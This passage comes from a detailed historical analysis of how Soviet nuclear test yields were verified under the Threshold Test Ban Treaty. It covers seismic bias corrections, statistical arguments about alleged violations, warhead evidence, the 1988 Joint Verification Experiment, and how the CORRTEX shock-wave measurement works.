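The Office of Technology Assessment counted about 10 Soviet tests with central yield estimates above 150 kt, out of more than 200 since the treaty was signed. The exact number depends on the method, and this count assumes a bias correction below 0.35. The same method put about as many American tests above the limit, but American officials, who knew the true yields, maintained that those tests had complied. If they were right, scatter alone could produce about ten apparent violations.

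This comparison is useful, but only if the two countries conducted similar numbers of tests close to 150 kt. It also provides little evidence about systematic error, since explosions in Nevada needed no bias correction.

According to the same study, every Soviet estimate lay within the 90 percent range expected of tests at or below 150 kt. This check is lenient because, with a factor-of-2 uncertainty, the 90 percent range around 150 kt extends to 269 kt, so every test in a series at 200 kt could pass individually. A series has to be judged together, and the largest explosions are the natural place to look.

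Sykes's group at Columbia used a bias of 0.35 to calculate yields for the six largest tests in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. The last column, added here, gives the chance that a 150 kt test would produce a P-wave reading at least as high as the one recorded, if random error is a factor of 1.45, as in Nevada. Yields are in kilotons.

| Test | P waves | P and Rayleigh waves | Chance of so high a P-wave reading from 150 kt |
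|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 1979 | 152 | 149 | 47% |
| 14 September 1980 | 150 | – | 50% |
| 27 December 1981 | 176 | 161 | 19% |
| 4 July 1982 | 158 | – | 39% |
| 14 July 1984 | 140 | – | 64% |
| 27 October 1984 | 140 | – | 64% |

None of these readings is surprising for a legal test. The P-wave yields average 153 kt, or 150 kt if the combined values are used for the two tests that have them.

The six readings are also close together, with a standard deviation of 13 kt for P waves alone and 9 kt for the combined values. If random error had been a factor of 2, estimates for six tests at 150 kt would typically have had a standard deviation of more than 50 kt. Choosing only the largest readings from a longer list narrows the spread, though hardly by that much. Most of the official factor of 2 must therefore have been an allowance for systematic error, as the Office of Technology Assessment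 said.

Six explosions of such similar size suggest that the testers were working up to a ceiling. The similarity does not show where that ceiling lay, because an error in the bias correction shifts all six estimates together. If the correct bias had been 0.2 instead of 0.35, the slope of the Nevada formula would put the average at about 235 kt, and the estimates would still be clustered. Sykes's group had separate grounds for using 0.35, which brought the P waves into agreement with the surface waves.

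Evernden and Marsh could not fully explain five high readings, which averaged 175 kt, but those readings look less troubling in this light. They gave that average an uncertainty of 5 to 10 kt, which reflects only how closely the magnitudes agreed. It leaves out differences in how well each explosion transmitted its energy to the rock, which contribute to the factor of 1.45 found in Nevada.

It also does not account for the five being chosen because they were the highest readings, which in any list tend to be those that error has raised. If the Soviet Union had conducted ten tests at exactly 150 kt, and random error was a factor of 1.45, the five highest readings would average about 173 kt. Nobody outside the Soviet Union knew how many tests took place at the limit, so this does not prove that the excess was an artefact. But selection and random error could explain an excess of that size without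 cheating or a further correction to the formula.

Livermore's statistical study of the estimated Soviet yields made better use of the record than counting the tests above a threshold. A country under no limit tests at whatever yields its weapons require, while one constrained by a limit tends to accumulate tests just below it. Above the limit, the number of estimates then drops about as fast as random error allows. Analysts who know the size of that error can look for such a drop in the distribution and estimate the yield at which it occurs.

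Milo Nordyke told the Senate that the Soviet Union was observing some yield limit and that the best estimate of that limit was consistent with 150 kt. The first claim is firmer because it requires only comparing Soviet tests with one another. The second, like every other figure in kilotons, depends on the bias correction.

Livermore had held this view for some time. Evernden and Marsh report that Michael May of Livermore had written in a letter that the laboratory's internal documents showed no evidence of Soviet cheating. They add that its director, Roger Batzel, repeated the finding to Congress in March 1985. That was six weeks after Reagan's second report had called a violation likely. Finding no evidence of cheating does not prove compliance, but it is hard to reconcile with a charge that rested mainly on the same seismic record.

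### Why a cheater could not use random error

A country planning a violation cannot choose whether random error will make its test look smaller or larger. Much of the alarm about the factor of 2 overlooked this and assumed that the Soviet Union could test undetected between 150 and 300 kt. At a hearing in early 1987, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan suggested to Nordyke that a country setting out to test at 300 kt might appear on American instruments to have tested at 450. Nordyke agreed that it could well look like 450 or 500, and said that an evader would have to take this into account. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300 kt test is as likely to be measured above 600 kt as below 150.

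Repeated violations are easier to detect. Suppose a country conducts ten tests at 200 kt and the whole factor of 2 in uncertainty is random. The chance that at least one estimate exceeds 300 kt is nearly three in four. Even if none does, the average reveals the violation. Averaging ten estimates divides the logarithm of the factor by √10, which reduces a factor of 2 to about 1.25. An average of 200 kt would then have a 95 percent range of about 160 to 250 kt, which excludes 150 kt. Rayleigh and Lg waves would make the violation harder still to hide, because their random errors need not match those of the P waves.

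Systematic error can give a cheater a margin, but only if it makes the estimates too low. If American estimates were consistently low by a factor of 1.3, the Soviet Union could test repeatedly at 195 kt and the estimates would scatter around 150 kt. Averaging them would not expose the excess. To exploit the error, the Soviet government would also have to know, or at least strongly suspect, that it existed.

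The Soviet Union could have found out how the American estimates erred, since it knew the true yields and could compare them with whatever American officials disclosed. But the known error, the low correction of 1977, made the estimates too high rather than too low. If the disputed tests were legal, Moscow could infer from each American protest that the estimates were too high, which gave it a reason to stay further below the limit.

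The safe margin therefore depended on an error that nobody had found, in the opposite direction from the one seismologists had identified. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that calibrating the test site would largely remove even the possibility of such an error.

A government that wanted only one explosion at 180 kt, and could tolerate being asked about it, ran a modest risk. If the estimate came out high, the government could claim a slight, unintended breach under the understanding that accompanied the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment conceded this and recommended setting the threshold at a level where a small excess would have no special military value.

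### What reading should count as a violation

An estimated yield has to exceed the limit by some margin to justify an accusation. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the treaty with an American speed limit of 55 miles per hour. An estimate of 160 kt corresponds to 58.7 mph, and the police do not write tickets at that speed because speedometers and radar are imperfect. Above 65 mph, they no longer doubt that the driver was speeding. By that standard, the office concluded, it would take a calculated yield of about 180 to 190 kt to say that a violation had probably occurred.

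The comparison makes the principle clear, but the number suits a better instrument than the United States had. The formula given earlier shows how often tests of various yields would read above 190 kt, assuming that the bias correction is right:

| True yield | Factor of 2 | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kt | 25% | 12% | 4% |
| 200 kt | 56% | 60% | 65% |
| 300 kt | 91% | 99% | over 99.9% |

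With a factor of 2, one in four legal tests at the 150 kt limit would count as a probable violation. With a factor of 1.3, the 190 kt cutoff works about as the study intended, but the middle row hardly changes. Even the better method would put a third of 200 kt tests below 190 kt, so no available method could reliably distinguish a slight excess from a legal test using a single explosion.

American officials allowed for measurement error when the test was their own. Van der Vink and Paine report that CORRTEX gave a yield above 150 kt for the American explosion that Soviet scientists watched in August 1988, and that the State Department then declared the test "in conformity" with the limit. The chief American negotiator, Paul Robinson, said that the yield had been clearly below the threshold. They had good grounds, since the United States knew far more about its own device than it could learn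 from a single reading. Washington had no comparable knowledge of Soviet devices, but a reading slightly above the limit was no stronger evidence of a violation for a Soviet test in Kazakhstan than for an American test in Nevada.

### How accurate was accurate enough?

According to van der Vink and Paine, the Nixon and Ford administrations accepted a factor of 2 because they expected seismic stations to expose any sustained testing above the threshold. A single undetected test would bring the Soviet Union less military advantage than the treaty denied it. This argument fits the statistics well because it accepts that one test may go undetected and relies on evidence accumulated from many.

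By 1987 the standard had become a factor of 1.3, the accuracy that the administration claimed for CORRTEX. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that many people thought officials had chosen the number because the new system could meet it. The office objected that a government should first decide how much protection it needs, and then ask which instruments can provide it.

Barker's argument that tests at 300 to 450 kt had come to matter more since 1974 was a respectable case for a stricter standard, but the table shows that the stricter standard added little protection against them. With a factor-of-2 uncertainty, a 300 kt test already read above 190 kt nine times in ten. The larger gain was protection from false accusations, which fell from one legal test in four to one in 25, though officials seldom gave that as their reason for wanting CORRTEX.

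Quoting only the 95 percent range also made the two standards look further apart than necessary. If a test measures 150 kt, the true yield has a 95 percent chance of lying between roughly 115 and 195 kt with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, about an 80 percent chance with a factor of 1.5, and still about a 50 percent chance with a factor of 2. The Office of Technology Assessment saw no real reason to prefer 95 percent when comparing monitoring systems, yet this convention for reporting measurements had gradually become a test of whether the treaty could be verified.

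The choice matters because different decisions need different amounts of proof. Asking for better instruments requires only a reasonable doubt about the existing ones, but accusing another government of a likely violation requires evidence that the violation is more probable than not. William Burns, director of the arms control agency, had conflated the two in his June 1988 testimony.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) ruled out any major violation on the basis of the government's revised estimates. The committee found the pattern of testing consistent with full compliance or with "a few slight violations", for which it could see no clear military purpose. It also accepted that the Soviet Union could test slightly above 150 kt without the United States being certain of it. The committee considered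 the government's inability to decide between compliance and violation sufficient reason to negotiate stricter verification, but did not treat it as evidence that the Soviet Union had cheated.

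## Evidence from weapons design, testing patterns and Soviet conduct

American weapon designers suspected in the 1960s that the Nevada formula exaggerated Soviet yields, before seismologists could explain why. The yields calculated using that formula implied a test programme that made little sense to people who built thermonuclear weapons. Evernden and Marsh revived this argument in 1987. By then both sides were also citing Soviet warheads, the timing of the largest tests and the Soviet government's behaviour.

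### Similar weapons, similar tests

A thermonuclear weapon has two nuclear stages. The first, called the primary, gives off X-rays that compress and ignite the fuel in the second. Richard Wagner, a senior Pentagon official, told a House committee in 1986 that the primary was the best indicator of whether a weapon would work. Designers could test it at low yield and be reasonably confident that the whole weapon would perform at full yield. From this and similar remarks, Evernden and Marsh inferred that primaries yield at most 10 to 20 kt. A country developing such weapons should therefore conduct many tests around that size and fewer large ones.

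Comparing the two countries required American yields, most of which were secret. But the US government had announced the depth of nearly every Nevada explosion, and the usual burial depth increases with the cube root of the yield:

depth in feet = D × Y^(1/3)

Explosions of announced yield had values of D, the "scale depth", between about 400 and 450 feet. Evernden and Marsh used 450, which gives a yield of 10 kt for an explosion at 970 feet and 150 kt for one at 2,390 feet. The calculated yield is inversely proportional to the cube of D, so if the true scale depth was 400 feet, using 450 makes the yield 30 percent too low.

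Evernden and Marsh could check the yields they inferred from burial depth against real ones. *Militarily Significant Nuclear Explosive Yields* (1985), by the Livermore physicist Kidder, gave the distribution of American test yields from 1980 to 1984. Sixty-two percent of tests were below 20 kt and none were above 150 kt, and yields clustered near 10 kt and just under the limit. The inferred yields had much the same distribution, except that none from 1981 to 1984 exceeded 113 kt. Evernden and Marsh suggested that the testers had buried their largest devices at a slightly smaller scale depth. With a scale depth of about 410 feet, the 113 kt estimate would become 150 kt.

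Evernden and Marsh compared the first three years of underground testing in each country. American tests from 1963 to 1965 were most frequent at a few kilotons and fairly evenly spread from 10 to 56 kt. Without a bias correction, Soviet tests from 1964 to 1966 appear most frequent at 80 to 112 kt, with none between 10 and 14 kt. That pattern would mean that Soviet designers were testing very few primaries or using primaries of about 100 kt. With a correction of 0.45, the peak moves to about 22 to 31 kt and the two countries' patterns look alike. Evernden and Marsh concluded that the bias at Semipalatinsk was distinctly greater than 0.35.

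The histograms are too coarse for that conclusion. Each bar spans a factor of 1.4 in yield, or 0.12 magnitude units, so changing the bias from 0.35 to 0.45 moves a test by less than one bar. Evernden and Marsh also applied their formula for large explosions to the small ones, although their own data showed that the relation between magnitude and yield changes at about 50 kt. The comparison is good evidence against a bias near zero, but weaker evidence against the official 0.2, which would put the Soviet peak at about 45 to 63 kt.

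All of this assumes that the two countries were building similar weapons at a similar stage of development, and dividing their tests between primaries and complete weapons in similar proportions. Evernden and Marsh thought physics and military needs made these similarities nearly inevitable. But John Pike, writing in the same issue of the Federation of American Scientists' journal as Kidder, argued that large Soviet missiles could carry heavy warheads, so until recently Soviet designers had had little need for the light, efficient designs on which American missiles depended.

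The later histograms show how much depends on this assumption. From 1965 to 1974, American tests were spread fairly evenly between 20 and 1,000 kt, while Soviet yields at Semipalatinsk, calculated with a bias of 0.45, clustered at 15 to 30 kt. Evernden and Marsh attributed the mismatch to less advanced Soviet designs, and thought that Soviet testing after 1976 resembled American testing five to ten years earlier. They may have been right about the lag, but hardly any pattern of testing could count against their argument if a match is taken to confirm the bias and a mismatch is explained by a lag.

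### Warheads and the tests behind them

Intelligence estimates of Soviet warheads offered a check on the seismic method at higher yields. Between 1973 and 1976 the Soviet Union deployed five strategic missile systems, including multiple-warhead versions of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19. The CIA estimated their warheads at 300 to 600 kt from non-seismic evidence. Peter Samuel pointed out in *Defense Week* in 1985 that, according to yields calculated with the official bias correction, the Soviet Union had never tested in that range before 1976. Either the seismic method or the warhead estimates had to be wrong. Lynn Sykes argued in a letter to the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the bias correction was wrong.

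Five explosions at Novaya Zemlya before 1976 had magnitudes between 6.4 and 6.5. The Nevada formula used by Evernden and Marsh gives these yields:

| Bias correction | Yield at mb 6.4 | Yield at mb 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,120 kt | 1,500 kt |
| 0.20 | 630 kt | 840 kt |
| 0.35 | 410 kt | 545 kt |
| 0.40 | 355 kt | 475 kt |
| 0.45 | 305 kt | 410 kt |

With a correction of 0.2, all five exceed the CIA's range, and Evernden and Marsh knew of no Soviet warhead that would have required such tests. Every correction from 0.35 to 0.45 brings all five within the range, so comparing them with the warheads doesn't show which of those values is right. The comparison is also only weak evidence against 0.2, since 630 kt is just 5 percent above the top of the range.

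Evernden and Marsh assumed that the Soviet Union had tested these warheads at full yield. Pike thought a new design might need testing at only a quarter to a third of full yield. The argument also depends on each magnitude coming from a single warhead, but the Soviet Union often fired several devices together in the Arctic. *Borovoye Archive for Novaya Zemlya Underground Nuclear Tests, 1967–1990* (2001), from the American seismology consortium IRIS, lists a test of four explosions on 28 August 1972 with a magnitude of 6.49. With a bias of 0.35, that magnitude gives a total yield of about 530 kt. Four equal devices would have yielded about 130 kt each, although one large device could have produced most of the total.

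The largest Soviet underground test also makes the agreement between Arctic magnitudes and CIA warhead estimates less convincing. On 12 September 1973, according to Columbia University's State of the Planet, four devices at Novaya Zemlya released a total of 4.2 megatons. IRIS lists the magnitude as 6.97, for which the Nevada formula with a bias of 0.35 gives only 2.1 megatons. The true bias may be much smaller, or the formula may not work for groups of devices or for yields of several megatons. The test is too unusual to settle the size of the bias.

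The link between tests and particular weapons is somewhat stronger at Shagan River. Sykes calculated yields of 154, 138 and 193 kt for three tests there between November 1972 and July 1973. A few years later the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile, and the submarine-launched SS-N-18, each with three warheads. The weight these missiles could carry suggested warheads of 140 to 200 kt, which agrees well with the calculated yields. If Sykes had used a bias of 0.2 instead of 0.351, his formula would have put the three tests at roughly 215 to 300 kt, too large for those warheads. But nobody outside the Soviet programme knew which test was for which missile.

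The accusers drew the opposite conclusion from Soviet warheads. *A Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that Moscow was unlikely to have introduced megaton-range warheads on new missiles in the late 1970s without testing well above 150 kt. But Moscow could have done that testing before the limit took effect in March 1976, so the warheads are poor evidence of large tests after that date. Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, testified in 1987 that the United States had used high-yield tests just before the deadline to certify warheads for the later MX and Trident II missiles. According to van der Vink and Paine, he said Livermore normally assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same. Sykes counted a number of Soviet explosions of 500 kt or more in the twenty months between the treaty's signature and the start of the limit.

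### Why the Kazakh tests grew

Nobody disputed that the seismic magnitudes of the largest tests at Semipalatinsk rose from about 5.8 to 6.2 within a few years of the limit. As Evernden put it, either the Soviet Union was soon testing far above the limit or the United States had overestimated Soviet yields for years.

The accusers found the timing suspicious because the increase came after the United States decided in 1977 to lower its estimates. Jeremy Stone wrote in the federation's journal in 1985 that some in the US government went further and accused the Soviet Union of discovering the new correction and exploiting it. Stone said this had proved false but did not explain how.

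The magnitudes make it unlikely that the Soviet Union knew the correction and used it to hide violations. With a correction of 0.2, the published Nevada formula gives 150 kt for an explosion of magnitude 5.9, so a government trying to hide behind the correction would have stopped near there. The same calculation gives more than twice the limit for the explosions at 6.2, which brought protests. Those explosions also count against the Heritage Foundation's version, in which Moscow tested above the limit but within the factor-of-2 uncertainty.

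A lull in large tests at Shagan River, which began before the limit took effect, also weakens the accusers' case. Sykes found no explosion above 120 kt there between the 193 kt test of July 1973 and June 1979. The Soviet Union had therefore gone nearly three years without a test above 120 kt at the site before the limit applied. This makes it easier to believe the almost three years of restraint under the limit that the Heritage Foundation doubted. The larger tests of 1979 returned to yields used there in 1972 and 1973. The kiloton figures depend on the bias, but comparisons between explosions at the same site hardly do, and by Sykes's calculations no later explosion at Shagan River was as large as the one in July 1973.

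Stone offered a simpler explanation, that the Soviet Union had conducted its 150 kt tests at Novaya Zemlya before the treaty and then moved them to Semipalatinsk, where it had previously kept to 50 kt or less. This can't be right as it stands. The three tests of 1972 and 1973 were far above 50 kt, and Sykes found no others between 120 and 400 kt at any Soviet site from 1970 to June 1979, so there were no 150 kt tests at Novaya Zemlya in those years to move.

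The limit ended the much larger Arctic explosions, which had peaked in the early 1970s, according to *Nuclear Testing at Novaya Zemlya*. Designers who wanted to check a large warhead now had to test it at reduced yield, and they could do that in Kazakhstan. Kidder cited the need for reduced-yield tests as part of the reason American tests clustered near 150 kt. Sykes found that Soviet tests clustered near 138 kt and presumed that at least some did so for the same reason. This would also explain the delay in testing near the limit, since both countries had just tested their next generation of large warheads at full yield and might not have needed such tests for several years. The explanation is an inference from American practice, but it accounts for the Soviet pattern without assuming a violation or a coincidence.

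### What cheating would have gained

Evernden and Marsh doubted that the Soviet Union would gain any technical advantage by testing at 175 kt instead of 150. Pike's rule of thumb supports their view for large warheads. A quarter to a third of a 500 kt warhead's yield is 125 to 165 kt, so a legal test could already provide most of what designers needed. A 300 kt test would have reached 60 percent of the same warhead's yield, a more useful gain. The lack of motive is therefore evidence against a small deliberate excess, but not against the large violations the accusers alleged.

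Even a small excess could have been useful for testing a deployed weapon again at full yield, since the Soviet arsenal probably contained warheads of 140 to 200 kt. The United States had tested weapons taken from its stockpile about 40 times, according to *A Flawed Test Ban Treaty*. Repeating the 193 kt test of 1973 would have required exceeding the limit by nearly 30 percent. Nobody has shown that Soviet commanders wanted such a test, but the claim of "no technical advantage" is too sweeping.

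Sykes and Davis argued in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (1987) that compliance had restrained the development of Soviet warheads. If so, the restraint also gave the Soviet Union a reason to break the limit, so motive alone could support either side of the dispute.

### The offer to calibrate the site

In the summer of 1987 General Nikolai Chervov, who handled arms reductions for the Soviet military, invited the United States to bring a nuclear device to a Soviet test range and explode it to calibrate its instruments. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Favors U.S. Plan for A-Monitoring* reported that the American negotiator Max Kampelman had never heard a Soviet official make such an offer.

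If the Soviet Union had been breaking the limit, the offer would have been a serious risk. The United States had kept its seismic records, so one explosion of known yield would have helped it recalculate the yields of all earlier tests at the site. Suppose the magnitude 6.2 explosions had really been 300 kt. With the slope of Sykes's formula, a 150 kt American device at the same place would have registered only about 5.96, making the past violations obvious.

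This is better evidence than a denial, but it has weaknesses. Chervov spoke more than a decade after the limit took effect, and for a new leadership. Mikhail Gorbachev's government later promised to correct the treaty violation at the Krasnoyarsk radar, so it was evidently willing to accept some embarrassment over its predecessors' conduct. It may also have had other reasons to cooperate. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that Moscow did not want to offend Washington while it sought agreements on strategic and conventional forces. Van der Vink and Paine suspected that Soviet weapon scientists, like some American officials, welcomed on-site measurement as a distraction from a complete test ban.

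Moscow had also declined Reagan's 1986 invitation to send scientists to watch a test in Nevada, as the New Zealand newspaper The Press reported in *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site* (1986). *Physics Today*, the magazine of the American Institute of Physics, reported that the Soviet government would not let its scientists attend a demonstration of CORRTEX, which it considered irrelevant to a complete ban. The Soviet government also restricted the Natural Resources Defense Council's seismic stations when it resumed testing in February 1987.

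These refusals look less like concealment given what Moscow did accept. It had allowed those stations around its main test site. Under Brezhnev, during earlier talks on a complete test ban, it had also agreed to an American seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow. Van der Vink and Paine record that the United States then withdrew its proposal because of export controls imposed after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. A station at Obninsk, far from Kazakhstan, would not have calibrated the test site by itself, but it would have given American analysts a record of Soviet tests from inside the country.

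The two governments followed up on Chervov's invitation. By 9 December 1987, the Soviet Union had formally agreed to let the United States use CORRTEX at the Soviet test site for one or two calibration explosions, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

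## The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment

In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment (JVE), the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a nuclear device at its own test site while scientists from the other country measured the yield there. For the first time, American scientists had their own measurement of a yield at Shagan River, which they could use to check the disputed seismic formulas.

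### Two governments with different aims

When low-level talks on nuclear testing began in the summer of 1986, the Soviet delegation pressed for a complete ban verified by seismic stations, while the American delegation wanted to add on-site measurement to the two unratified treaties. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb 1988) dates the first Soviet suggestion of experiments at both test sites to April 1987, a few months before General Chervov's invitation. Frederick Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, had also worked on the Office of Technology Assessment's study.

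On 17 September 1987 the two governments announced full-scale negotiations, which opened in Geneva in November. They agreed to leave both treaties unchanged, write a new verification protocol for each, and discuss further limits on testing only after ratification. This order suited the Reagan administration, which opposed further limits, but also gave Moscow a commitment to discuss them eventually.

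On 9 December Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze issued a statement on how the experiment would proceed. Twenty specialists from each country toured the other's test site in January 1988, and drilling began in March. Soviet scientists were at the Nevada Test Site from late April, according to Deseret News' *5th underground n test of 1988 jolts las vegas* (1988). American specialists started work in Kazakhstan, also in April, according to an article from the Soviet newspaper Izvestia translated in JPRS's *Arms Control* (1988), a US government collection of foreign press reports. The formal agreement, signed at the Moscow summit on 31 May, ran to 105 single-spaced pages with its annex.

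In a statement of 17 August, published by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House called CORRTEX "the most accurate technique available" for the two treaties and said the experiment should give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine American use of the technique. The United States had insisted on using CORRTEX to measure every Soviet test above 50 kt, according to *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban* (1988), a paper for a colloquium of the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

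Igor Palenykh, who led the Soviet delegation in Geneva, wanted to combine methods. He told Izvestia that distant seismic measurement "must play a leading role", alongside whatever parts of the American technique proved acceptable. He also expected the methods to help verify later agreements that would reduce the number and size of tests and finally end them.

### The plan for the two explosions

Each device was to yield between 100 kt and the treaty limit of 150 kt. Scientists from both countries would place sensing cables in the hole that held the device and in a second hole beside it. Each country would also record the explosions at five designated seismic stations of its own and could use the rest of its national network.

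To help with the seismic measurements, the two governments exchanged data on 28 June about five earlier large tests at each site, including their yields and the local geology. For the first time, each side could calibrate its distant readings with the other's figures, though neither could confirm them.

The Soviet Union originally proposed that each country supply the device for the other's test site. American scientists would then have known from the design of their own device roughly what the explosion in Kazakhstan should yield. In the final plan, each country used its own device at its own test site, so the visiting scientists had no yield estimate independent of the methods they were comparing.

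The two governments dealt with this by agreeing to treat the hydrodynamic measurement from the cable in the main hole as the true yield. Hydrodynamic methods, such as CORRTEX, track the shock wave while it is still so strong that the rock behaves like a fluid. The governments were therefore using one form of hydrodynamic measurement to judge another, and an error that affected both cables equally would not have been detected.

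According to Lamb, the United States also chose not to record the Kazakh explosion at nearby seismic stations because it so strongly favoured hydrodynamic methods. Such recordings would have tested how well seismic monitoring worked from inside the country, which was the alternative that critics of CORRTEX proposed.

An An-124 heavy transport aircraft carried Soviet instruments to the United States on 14 June, and American equipment reached Semipalatinsk in July. Paul Robinson, the chief American negotiator, put the American share of the cost at about $25 million, including the explosion in Nevada. The Soviets estimated their share at 20 million roubles.

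### How CORRTEX works

CORRTEX stands for Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments. A crew drills a "satellite" hole parallel to the one that holds the device and slightly deeper. For an explosion near 150 kt, the satellite hole is about 650 metres deep, and its bottom should be within about 10 metres of the device. The crew lowers a coaxial cable into the satellite hole and connects the upper end to a recorder on the surface.

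The recorder sends electrical pulses down the cable, one every 10 to 90 microseconds. Each pulse travels at about 200,000 km per second, reflects from the far end and returns, so its round-trip time gives the length of the cable. The recorder uses the electromagnetic pulse from the explosion as the starting time.

The shock wave spreads through the rock and reaches the cable within about a millisecond, crushing and short-circuiting it. The next pulse reflects from the crushed point instead of the original end, so its round trip is shorter. As the shock wave expands, it crushes the cable progressively higher up, and the recorder tracks the crushing point to within about 5 cm.

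The analyst then converts cable length into the radius of the shock wave. If the cable is *d* metres to the side of the device, and the crushing point has risen *h* metres above the place where the wave first hit the cable, the radius is

R = √(*d*² + *h*²)

This assumes a spherical shock wave and a vertical cable. A cable that bends needs a longer calculation.

To get from radius to yield, American analysts used an equation called the Los Alamos formula:

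R = a W^(1/3) (t/W^(1/3))^b

R is the radius in metres, t is the time since the explosion in milliseconds, and W is the yield in kilotons. Lamb uses a = 6.29 and b = 0.475. The cube roots appear because shock waves from large and small explosions in the same rock develop in the same way, except that the distances and times increase in proportion to the cube root of the yield.

For a 150 kt explosion, the cube root of the yield is 5.31. At one millisecond, dividing the time by 5.31 gives 0.188, and raising that to the power 0.475 gives 0.452. The radius is therefore 6.29 × 5.31 × 0.452, or about 15.1 metres.

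Yield appears twice in the formula, and the two appearances partly cancel. Collecting them gives

R = 6.29 W^0.175 t^0.475

The radius therefore depends only weakly on yield. At one millisecond, the shock wave from a 300 kt explosion has a radius of 17.1 metres, only 2 metres more than that from a 150 kt explosion. Estimating yield from radius means raising the radius to the power 1/0.175, or about 5.7, which greatly magnifies any error. Measuring a 15.1-metre radius as one metre too large raises the estimated yield from 150 to 216 kt, and measuring it as one metre too small lowers the estimate to 101 kt.

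By the same formula, the effect of a one-metre error falls as the wave expands, from about 77 kt at half a millisecond to about 36 kt at 2.7 milliseconds. Analysts use this range of times for a 150 kt explosion. Lamb gives 50 kt per metre as a round figure.

An error in the distance between the two holes can affect the yield estimate much more than the recorder's 5 cm error. If the analyst believes the cable is 10 metres from the device when it is really 11, a reading at one millisecond would make an explosion of about 190 kt look like one of 150. Surveyors use laser or gyroscopic instruments to measure the separation at a depth of more than 600 metres, where holes that start parallel may have drifted. Some analysts treat the separation as another unknown and calculate it from the readings. If the cable is not straight inside its hole, the wave crushes more of it than the analyst expects,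 and the estimated yield is too high.

### Rock, canisters and the factor of 1.3

The Los Alamos formula is a curve fitted to data from past American tests rather than derived from the laws governing shock waves. It works because, over a certain range of distances, the shock wave happened to expand at about the same rate in all the rocks for which the United States had good data. These included granite, basalt and volcanic tuff, almost all of them at the Nevada Test Site. Nobody fully understood why the rate was so similar, and experts knew of other rocks in which it differed.

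The formula is valid only for times from 0.1 to 0.5 milliseconds multiplied by the cube root of the yield. For a 150 kt explosion, the wave expands from about 11 to 24 metres in that time. An analyst who does not know the yield has to guess it, use the readings from the corresponding interval to calculate a new yield, and repeat until the result stops changing.

Choosing the wrong interval can cause a large error in the estimated yield. Piledriver, an American test in granite, had an announced yield of 62 kt. Van der Vink and Paine report that a simple average over a broad interval of readings gave 110 kt, while a narrower interval, chosen from experience with similar tests, gave 60 kt. In loose sediment, even the correct interval may not give an accurate yield. For one small explosion in Nevada alluvium, Lamb found that the formula gave, on average, only 60 percent of the true yield.

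Hard rock like that at Shagan River posed a different problem, because the shock wave splits in two as it weakens. In granite, the split occurs when the pressure has fallen to about 200,000 times that of the atmosphere, somewhere between 17 and 30 metres from a 150 kt explosion. A faster, weaker wave then runs ahead of the main one, and if it crushes the cable first, the explosion appears larger than it is. At that distance, the split could affect the last of the useful readings.

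The canister around the device can also distort the yield measurement. American canisters, which hold the device and its measuring equipment, can be 15 metres long, as large as the shock radius being measured. A long canister may produce a shock wave that starts out as a cylinder, and the cable then registers only part of the yield. Van der Vink and Paine cite calculations in which placing the device at one end of its canister changed the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. Even with a compact arrangement, uncertainty about the materials inside could produce errors of 20 to 30 percent.

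A country measuring its own test knows all this and can allow for it, but a visiting team has to rely on an agreement that limits the size of the canister and lets the team examine the rock and watch the device being lowered into the hole. Its members may spend ten weeks at the site. Cables near the device also tend to pick up the electromagnetic pulse, which can reveal details of the weapon's design. American engineers therefore built the CORRTEX recorder to avoid capturing those details.

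The State Department claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within 15 percent in Nevada for explosions above 50 kt, based on comparisons with radiochemical measurements, in which scientists calculate the yield from the products of the nuclear reactions. For Shagan River it predicted accuracy to within a factor of 1.3. The United States had used a CORRTEX cable in the main hole in about 100 tests, but van der Vink and Paine trace the prediction to only four experiments with a satellite hole, all in Nevada. Nobody had comprehensively reviewed the method's accuracy, and some scientists who knew it well thought the error might be somewhat larger.

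American officials also called CORRTEX a "direct" measurement, unlike seismology. Lamb rejected the distinction. In both methods the explosion sends a signal through rock to an instrument, and an analyst infers the yield from the signal with a formula based on earlier tests. CORRTEX has the advantage that its signal crosses about 15 metres of rock, which a visiting team can sample, instead of thousands of kilometres of the Earth's interior. But small features near the explosion, such as a canister or a layer of gravel, affect CORRTEX more than they affect a distant seismic station. The two methods therefore have largely different errors, which makes comparing them worthwhile.

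### Kearsarge

The Nevada explosion, code-named Kearsarge, took place on schedule on 17 August 1988. The governments exchanged their data in Geneva on 30 August, and within ten days the Washington Post had the CORRTEX readings of about 155 and 163 kt. These readings led TASS to write of an American "violation". They presumably came from the two holes. If so, the reading from the main hole, which the governments had agreed to treat as the true yield, was above the treaty limit, since both readings exceeded 150 kt.

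The device was supposed to yield about 140 kt. Lamb calculated how likely such readings were if it did and CORRTEX was as accurate in Nevada as the State Department claimed. The chance of a single reading above 160 kt was about 1 in 40, and the chance of a pair with one reading above 150 kt and the other above 160 kt was about 1 in 300.

The second figure overstates the problem, because any fault in the formula would have shifted both readings together. The first figure is a fairer guide, but it still suggests that the device exceeded its planned yield or that the claimed 15 percent uncertainty was optimistic. With a factor of uncertainty of 1.3, a 140 kt explosion would read above 160 kt about 15 percent of the time, so such a reading would be unremarkable. The Department of Energy reportedly ordered a radiochemical measurement.

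Distant seismic stations did better, at least on the published figures. TASS reported that Soviet stations measured 140 kt, and Lamb, citing American press reports, wrote that the US network had confirmed that yield. Both accounts may be right. Paul Richards of Columbia said the experiment should prove the reliability of traditional seismic methods.

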